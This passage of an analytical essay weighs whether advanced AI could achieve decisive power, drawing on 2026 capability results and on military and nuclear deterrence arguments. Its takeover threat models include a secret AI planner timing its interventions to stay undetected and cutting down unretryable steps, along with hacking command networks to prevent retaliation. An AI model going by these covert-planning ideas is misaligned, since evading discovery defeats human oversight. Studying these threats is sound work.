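A planner doesn't have to see far ahead if it can keep correcting its course. Pinball is a good example, though AI Impacts used it to show that prediction has a low ceiling. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball is unpredictable. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because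 they are tired.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if the unpredictability of chaotic systems made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence would plan no better than humans would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and continuing scientific progress suggests they haven't.

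The horizon formula shows how correction helps. Suppose errors again double every day, and a planner can measure its position to within 1 unit and tolerate an error of 100. Without corrections, it loses control during the seventh day. If it corrects its course every day, the error never exceeds 2 units and small pushes are enough. If it corrects every six days, it can stay in control but has to undo errors of up to 64 units. Another commenter on the pinball post makes the general point that speed of control, quality of prediction and power to intervene can substitute for one another. The control system in a fusion reactor, for example, isn't especially clever, but it reacts fast enough for the magnetic fields to hold a chaotic plasma in place.

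Keeping several options open also reduces the need for foresight. The same commenter lists nine ways to get a high pinball score without playing well, including paying a professional and putting new chips in the machine. A planner with five independent schemes that each have a 30 percent chance has an 83 percent chance that at least one works. But if all five depend on the same stolen servers, they can all fail at once.

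This reply defeats the claim that unpredictability alone makes a takeover impossible. But a planner that relies on steering is more dependent on access, because it has to keep observing the system and pushing it. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but only by adjusting what they do every day. Unlike clouds, people can resist. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* describes how Uber and Lyft drivers worked out how the companies' software set fares and then colluded to trigger higher ones. People who discover that a planner is steering them can manipulate it in the same way, or cut its connection.

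Frequent correction is a particular problem for anyone who has to stay hidden, because each intervention risks discovery. If that risk is 0.5 percent, a plot that needs a correction every day has only a 16 percent chance of staying secret for a year. With a correction every six days, the chance is 74 percent. If the planner measures 1,000 times better, it can wait 16 days between corrections, and the chance rises to 89 percent. Better prediction is therefore most useful to an AI or a small group working in secret. A government acting openly has much less need to see far ahead, because it can correct its course every day.

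## Reading the record of what AI systems have done

By late 2026, AI systems had done things in mathematics and cryptography that no human had managed, and some researchers drew conclusions from this progress about who would win a war between AI and humans. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". If a feedback loop does take AI to that point, Cotra expects the resulting systems to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower human civilisation very easily.

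Measured progress in AI is fairly good evidence about how soon much stronger systems will arrive, but much weaker evidence that they would gain a decisive advantage. Looking at what each achievement changed in the world, and who else had to act first, helps show why.

### The mathematics of 2026

One way to measure progress in mathematics is to count solutions to problems listed in advance. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) does this with several older lists, including David Hilbert's and Ben Green's, and finds that discovery has probably sped up, though the gain is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a newer list that also sorts problems by significance, because some results matter much more than others. In a discussion at Understanding AI in August 2026, three months before AI's most famous result, one participant said AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems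 on that list, mostly the less interesting ones.

A fixed list is better evidence than a company's announcements, because companies choose which successes to announce. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at public prices, or $200 each. The same participant at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures the company tried. If the figure was 1 percent and failures cost as much as successes, each solution would have cost about $20,000, which is still cheap.

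The most famous result is the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved in November. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any limit *x*, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is never far wrong. For all but small limits, the error is less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π). For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. People had already counted the primes below a trillion, but the proof covers every larger limit too.

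The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis was an extraordinary feat, but it gave the authors almost no power over anyone. Mathematicians can now drop the condition "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" from many theorems. But a code-breaker whose method relied on the hypothesis didn't need the proof, because they could already have tried the method to see whether it worked. The authors didn't need anyone's agreement, and the only help they needed was a computer to run Lean.

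Mathematicians also do a lot of work before an AI can start. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly. A planner who wants to weaken a rival government starts with a much vaguer problem, and has no one to make it precise.

### The attack on HAWK

Cryptography bears more directly on power than number theory does, because breaking a code can give an attacker access to other people's systems. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software comes from its supposed author. Its designers, some of them at Leiden University, meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a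 candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

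Developing and verifying the attack took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the people involved mainly managed the project and checked computations and supplied little cryptographic expertise.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so the attack exposed no bank accounts or military networks. In practice the attack helped defenders, because the flawed scheme will no longer become a standard.

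A hostile discoverer could have kept the flaw secret, waited for governments and companies to adopt HAWK, and then forged signatures on software updates. That would have required enough computing power to carry out the attack, and years in which nobody else found the flaw. With other models improving quickly, the secret might not have lasted. Still, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, HAWK shows that AI can cheaply find the kind of flaw that gives an attacker access.

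The same model also found an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. But the full cipher scrambles data through more rounds, so the faster attack did not give anyone access to data encrypted with it.

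Ordinary software flaws show a similar difference between discovery and use. *How much has discovery accelerated?* also finds that databases of known flaws have grown much faster over the past year than databases of flaws that attackers have exploited. For two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, AI accounts for most of the extra discoveries. The gap might exist because defenders repair flaws before anyone uses them, because the extra flaws are mostly minor, or because successful attackers haven't been caught yet.

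### How METR measures the length of tasks

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model has a 50 percent chance of completing. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve relating a model's success rate to the human time and found where it crosses 50 percent.

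AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses the time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes that METR gives Claude Opus 4.5. This means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long. The model itself might finish much sooner.

The best public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, models would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a working year (2,000 hours) by about autumn 2028.

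The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the figure for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A reported horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

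The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

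### What an even chance leaves out

An actor planning a coup would want a much better than 50 percent chance of success. Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves a model's ratio of successes to failures. A model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks then succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. On a task of one working year, it succeeds about 1.3 percent of the time.

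Suppose instead that the model's risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of a task, with hours measured by how long a human would take. Its 80 percent horizon is then almost 9 hours, close to the earlier figure, but it would complete the year-long task only about once in 2 × 10^22 attempts. METR's tasks are too short to show which assumption is closer to the truth for a plan that takes a year.

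The tasks also lack most of what makes a struggle for power difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. A computer could score every task automatically, no task involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. A bid for domination differs from these tasks in all four ways, and the other agents would be trying to stop it.

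Skill at checkable tasks has already had effects outside the tests, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. This skill is the most likely reason Anthropic's research has sped up, and faster research could produce systems that are better at everything else.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the company's agents on its own researchers' tasks, which are closer to ordinary work. It estimates that in October the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

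These figures suggest a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But progress was fast at lower success rates. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. So if the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months.

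### Reliability over many steps

A 1 percent risk of a mistake at each step leaves only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps correctly, but checking the work greatly raises that chance.

| How the AI handles mistakes | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 37% | 0.004% |
| A check catches 90% of mistakes, and the AI redoes those steps | 90% | 36% |
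| Three independent copies do each step, and the majority decides | 97% | 74% |
| The same vote, but all three copies share half of their mistakes | 60% | 0.6% |

The last row matters for AI because copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots. If a thousand copies all misjudged a general's character, they would outvote the one human adviser who knew better.

Software can be checked very effectively because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code. The finished system starts up on a laptop. A project of that size would almost certainly have failed without ways to find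 and fix mistakes.

But a planner can't redo a step that has alerted an opponent. Suppose a takeover has 90 steps that the AI can check and repeat until they are right, and 10 that it can try only once, each with an 80 percent chance of success. The whole plan succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Making the AI better at the 90 steps wouldn't improve those odds, because they already work. Redesigning the plan so that only three steps can't be retried would raise its chance to 51 percent. An AI that was good at planning would therefore try to reduce the number of these steps, and its opponents would try to increase it.

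### Research that a computer cannot mark

The best test of whether agents can handle open-ended projects comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

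The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand about how the agents would do, nine had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

But both papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with more than half of their budget for model usage unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning it.

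Anyone pursuing a long plan against opponents would also have to recognise a failing approach and spend limited resources well, so these failures bear directly on whether an AI could achieve its goals. The sample is tiny, though. An agent that produced an acceptable paper 30 percent of the time would still fail twice in a row about half the time. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, and it made nearly all the same mistakes, which is the clearest reason to take the result seriously. Both models are now several releases behind the best.

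METR's newer tests include similar work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Agents in ordinary business

AI agents can now complete some business projects that depend on an outside organisation. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), by a team including Kapoor, describes an agent that developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The paper records one avoidable human intervention, after the agent forgot where it had stored some login details.

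This result matters more than a coding score because it depended on Apple accepting the app. But Apple had no particular reason to refuse it. The researchers warn that app stores should prepare for large numbers of agent-made submissions, and a store that prepared might accept far fewer of them.

The best AI systems are still unreliable at routine office work. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent, according to Hindustan Times. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models that lead its capabilities index.

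An AI system that can't do a job as well as an employee can still be very useful to that employee. A company whose staff correct its AI agents' mistakes could get much more done, giving it an advantage over rivals. An AI trying to run a business secretly for its own purposes would have no such staff, so it would have to notice its own mistakes.

### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

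The measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A plausible cause of such a gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each attempt, as it can with a proof or a program.

Showing that the gap is *growing* requires at least two measurements of open-ended work, made in the same way at different times. The research experiment that Kapoor and colleagues cite, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped run, provides only one such measurement.

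Several results also point the other way. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well. Success on OpenAI's internal tasks has risen quickly, and forecasting bots have nearly caught up with professionals at predicting messy public events, although forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

The gap can also grow while AI improves rapidly at both kinds of work. Suppose success on checkable tasks rises from 50 to 90 percent, while success on open-ended tasks rises from 10 to 30 percent. The gap has grown from 40 to 60 points, but AI has become three times as likely to succeed at open-ended work. The 30 percent success rate is a better guide than the gap to whether an AI could carry out a contested plan.

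The gap could close suddenly if AI learned to judge open-ended work reliably, because developers could then use those judgements in training. Kirgis and colleagues found a hint of this ability. The AI reviewer used by the agents never accepted either of their two papers in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer can identify poor research or would have rejected any paper. METR's test is discouraging, because the models judged philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

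The most reasonable reading of the record is that AI systems do worse on open-ended tasks than on well-defined problems, that this gap has not been shown to be growing, and that performance on open-ended tasks is rising from a low level. This weakens any argument that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could therefore dominate the world, but it gives little reassurance about systems two or three years from now.

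### Which results should change the estimate

A new result should raise an estimate of how likely a claim is only to the extent that the result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to the claim that AI's skill will soon bring it success against determined opponents, and AI then proves another famous theorem. If the chance of that proof was 95 percent if the claim is true and 90 percent if it is false, the estimate should rise only to about 21 percent.

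Now suppose an agent runs a company for a year without human help and makes a profit against rivals who use equally good AI. If this had a 40 percent chance of happening with the claim true and a 5 percent chance with it false, the estimate rises to 67 percent. If the agent fails, the estimate falls only to about 14 percent, because failure was likely either way.

By this reasoning, the results in the table would be among the most informative.

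| Future result | Change in the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts repeatedly accept agents' answers to open-ended research questions | Up | The agents can choose a direction and abandon a bad one |
| Exploited software flaws start to increase as fast as known ones | Up | Discoveries are turning into access despite defenders |
| AI persuasion lasts for months when another AI argues the opposite case | Up | The advantage survives an opponent who has the same tools |
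| Scores on judgement tests stay flat through several generations of models while mathematics keeps improving | Down | Training on checkable tasks isn't spreading to judgement |
| Agents do well alone but fail whenever somebody tries to obstruct them | Down | Their success depends on cooperative surroundings |
| The 50 percent horizon doubles again on tasks of the same kind | Hardly any | Most people on both sides already expect it |

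The last row is only about whether skill converts into power. A longer horizon could still change estimates of how soon AI will take over research, and thus how large a lead could become.

How a test was run can matter as much as its result. An agent's win over rivals using last year's models shows the value of a year's lead, while a win over rivals using the same model shows something about planning or resources. If people quietly fixed the agent's mistakes, its success is evidence about a company or state using AI, and much weaker evidence about an AI acting alone.

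Failures also go out of date faster than successes. A model's successors can probably do anything it could do in July 2026, but its failures then may be weak evidence about models released the following spring. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and stronger models. If those agents also abandon good ideas after a few hours, the weakness will seem much less likely to be limited to one generation of models.

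## Testing the military route

AI's most striking achievements in 2026 were in mathematics, code-breaking and software, so the case that it could win a war against a major power rests on what it might help a state to build. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes that case most forcefully in *Situational Awareness*, where he imagines a leading state using billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. That would be like going from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft. In his scenario, robots also learn to do physical work, and robot factories then make billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors.

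Aschenbrenner's model for such a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If military technology advanced at 10 times its normal speed, that lead would equal 10 to 30 years of normal progress, which is comparable to the coalition's advantage, but a lead of three months would equal only two and a half years.

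Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold even against countries that have them. He thinks better sensors would find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund focused on AI, so he may profit if others come to expect rapid progress. This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to reject it.

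### From a better model to a stronger military

In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argues that a state can lead in AI and still gain nothing from it. He says it must first turn its AI into a specific competitive advantage, then have a "theory of victory", a plan for using that advantage to get the result it wants while an opponent tries to prevent it. Lohn expects AI to provide only a few decisive advantages, because opponents will find countermeasures and factors other than AI will delay projects. The leader's AI may also be only slightly better than its rivals', and only for a short time.

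Lohn describes six theories of victory. One is dominance, in which the stronger side enforces its will, and he considers this the main American approach to AI. Another is denial, which means stopping an opponent from achieving its goals. A country that wants to dominate the world has to enforce its will everywhere, while its rivals only have to stop it from doing so.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, also concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and Stokes thinks turning AGI into power could sometimes be unworkable.

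Engineers design and test a new weapon, factories produce it, and the armed forces train with it and fit it into their plans, communications and supply lines. The table shows these stages for an invented example, a network of underwater sensors for finding submarines.

| Stage | Years at the normal pace | AI makes design 10 times as fast | Better simulations and robot factories as well |
|---|---|---|---|
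| Design | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Production | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Training and integration | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 8.4 | 4.4 |

Even in the fastest case, a rival that notices the first tests and needs two years to build decoys will have them two years before the network is ready. If the leader hides the project until production ends, the decoys and the network will be ready at the same time. The last stage is the most debatable, because an automated force could learn new tactics through a software update, without having to retrain thousands of officers.

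Armed forces have usually been slow at that last stage. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a few months' lead in AI models militarily meaningless, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, makes the same point in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with security experts. He compares a military that can't adopt AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

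Earlier technologies that changed the whole economy followed a similar pattern. In *Engines of Power*, a study of electricity, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that such general-purpose technologies affect military strength broadly but late, largely by making civilian industry more productive. Countries with a strong industrial base in the technology gain the most. Pruet and colleagues mention that factories at first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power, and suspect that people may be using AI just as poorly today.

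This history supports the idea that AI could eventually bring a very large military advantage, but it counts against a sudden one. Unlike electricity, however, an AI might help shorten the delay in its own adoption if it could redesign factories and rewrite training manuals, though officers and officials would still have to accept its suggestions.

Slow procurement also hurts defenders. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up undersea sensing research tenfold. By 2040 the science would have reached the point planners had expected in about 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have deployed, and its designers had assumed that an opponent's technology would advance far more slowly.

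### Whether factories can keep up

Aschenbrenner's argument probably depends most on the production stage, since even an excellent interceptor design is no use until somebody builds thousands of them. News summaries alongside Shephard Media's *China's AI revolution threatens US* show how far current industry is from producing on that scale. In 2026, Iranian attacks depleted the missile stockpiles of American allies, and the Pentagon asked for money to buy nearly eight times as many of one Army interceptor as the year before.

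In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Nearly all of both is office work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent was the direct cost of what they sold, including materials, components and technicians' labour.

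These figures support a smaller reduction, by a factor of two to three. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall to 31 to 51 percent of their present level. A tenfold reduction would also require the direct costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could fall a long way. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But much of the difference pays for testing, which AI cannot do by thinking alone.

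A tenfold reduction is therefore possible, but it needs cheap physical production, which Aschenbrenner's robot factories are meant to provide. Whether those factories could multiply fast enough is mainly an economic question.

### What cleverness and speed can win on the battlefield

Alex Weisiger doubts that better weapons would bring quick victories, even without nuclear deterrence. Modern firepower destroys any force that gathers in one place, so armies spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AI that could simulate the whole battle might find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects those losses would still be heavy.

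Opponents also develop a response to each innovation. In Ukraine, each side used jamming equipment and simple netting against the other's drones. Weisiger adds that a military AI may have blind spots, especially when it is new, and that an enemy will look for them.

The attacker also has to replace what it loses, so production matters more to a long war than the cleverness of any one design. If the attacker starts with 90,000 drones, loses 2,000 a day and builds 500 a day, it will run out in 60 days. If robot factories build 2,500 a day instead, its stock grows by 500 a day, and the limit that Weisiger describes disappears.

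*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that RAND researchers expect large numbers of cheap, uncrewed weapons to become more effective relative to small numbers of excellent ones. AI will make targets easier to find, but armies can also use it to organise deception, so hiding remains possible. The researchers expect AI to make military networks more resilient in the long term, though attackers will always be able to get into some of them.

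Russia and Ukraine have technology of roughly the same generation, so their war is weak evidence about a war in which one side is 20 years ahead. Weisiger accepts that the Iraq War showed how badly an unprepared army does against an elite opponent, and he expects AI to widen that gap. His argument applies best to an advanced opponent that is a few years behind and has time to adapt.

Small differences in ability can occasionally matter a great deal. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap, a move that looks attractive until its consequences appear many decisions later. Suppose a supply route leads to disaster at the tenth decision. A planner who sees 12 decisions ahead can set this trap for one who sees only 8, but not for one who sees 10. Military advantage could therefore jump at a particular level of planning ability, although the victim may recover from one trap and become more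 careful.

A defender would be in the most danger if an opponent's AI could break into the defender's communications and sensors while keeping the opponent's own systems safe. The political scientist James Fearon is generally sceptical about AI dominance, but in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) he accepts that this could greatly strengthen an invading army in the short run. If both sides had such an AI, neither could trust its own equipment, which might make both more reluctant to attack.

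### Why a nuclear power can lose battles and survive

Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear missiles it can skip the first step, so even the losing side in a war can do terrible damage. Fearon considers this the essence of the nuclear revolution, and gives North Korea as an example. It has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's and 7 percent of America's. In 1900 a determined great power could have invaded such a country. Today North Korea's nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, even though the United States has thousands more.

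Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) also rejects the argument that a larger or more advanced arsenal lets a country compel other nuclear powers to do what it wants.

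Deterrence depends on being able to retaliate with a second strike. Pimpale lists three conditions for this to work. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order the strike, enough weapons must survive to carry it out, and the damage must be something the attacker cares about. An attacker can therefore try to stop the order, destroy the weapons or survive the retaliation.

### Stopping the order

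A decapitation strike, an attack on a country's leaders and communications, depends on speed. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missiles launched from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes. Leaders would need at least 15 minutes to judge the warning and order a response. An AI skilled at hacking could delay them further by corrupting radar and satellite data so that they doubted whether the attack was real.

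Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also take hacking seriously in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours about AI and deterrence. In her summary of the interview, Luisa Rodriguez calls hacking perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A better AI can't make a bomb reach a command bunker 700 metres underground, but the networks that connect the bunker to the missiles may have flaws.

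Defenders can cut those networks off from the internet, and Fearon suggests they could also send orders using random codes printed on paper. Some countries have systems designed to retaliate even if their leaders are dead or their communications have failed. The Soviet Union built one, nicknamed the "dead hand".

A successful decapitation would also probably only delay retaliation. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously, the attack might prevent decisions for minutes or hours. Someone could eventually restore contact with the surviving missiles, so the attacker would have to destroy them before then.

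An AI might instead persuade the victim's leaders not to retaliate, or take what it wants through many small demands, none of which seems worth a nuclear war. According to the same essay, such persuasion is likely to work well on a leader who has no AI, but much less well on one whose own AI checks every argument. The attacker also has to guess which demand will trigger retaliation, and leaders sometimes react violently to small provocations.

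### Finding and destroying the weapons

Submarines are slow, but they are usually the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy because nobody knows where they are. Pimpale proposes finding them from space. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine until the attack.

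An attacker would have to follow a submarine very closely to destroy it. Suppose the submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour and one warhead can destroy it from 5 kilometres away. An hour after the attacker loses contact, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres, which would take at least 4 warheads to cover. After six hours, it would take at least 144. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's whole arsenal at about 600 warheads, so an attacker with that arsenal could use nearly a quarter of it on one lost submarine.

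According to Pimpale, the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. A secret American study in 1983 concluded that, under generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. So a disarming strike is conceivable without far-fetched technology, although the United States never tried one.

The defender can make the search much harder by adding decoys and changing where it keeps its weapons. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon relies on, argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, because the data lack the necessary information and the problem grows too complex. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, countries could put their missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't reach them.

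Fearon's case is convincing for a country that has prepared its forces well and knows an attack might be coming. Pimpale concentrates on a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of these precautions are not in use. China and Russia normally keep their mobile missile launchers in garrisons, where they are easy to hit, and only a few submarines are at sea. If the defender becomes suspicious and disperses its forces, the attack becomes much harder, so the attacker must build enormous satellite and missile systems without making anyone suspicious. Pimpale suggests disguising orbiting weapons as data centres, but thinks that spies might well find out.

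### Surviving the blow

An attacker that misses a few of its enemy's weapons could try to shoot down the missiles fired in return. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have no interceptors left for a twelfth. Each of the 11 would have a 96 percent chance of being stopped, so the chance of stopping them all would be about 63 percent.

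Aschenbrenner points to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles. That was a remarkable defense against ordinary explosives, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the 1 percent that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

Interceptors in space could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But satellites circle the Earth, so only a small fraction are near the launch site at any moment. For this reason, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale's proposed constellation of about 100,000 could then stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer of the faster modern ones.

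The price of interceptors matters as much as the number needed. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. Stopping a missile then costs less than building one if one interceptor is enough. But if each extra missile requires 1,600 more interceptors in orbit, the defence costs $160 million per missile, and an interceptor would have to cost about $600 to break even. Interceptors on the ground avoid this problem, but they usually reach the warheads later, when the warheads are among decoys.

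A nuclear weapon can also be delivered without a missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly out of concern about American missile defences. Fearon thinks a country facing a perfect missile shield might smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Smuggling nuclear weapons would be an extremely dangerous way to preserve deterrence, but a desperate government might choose it.

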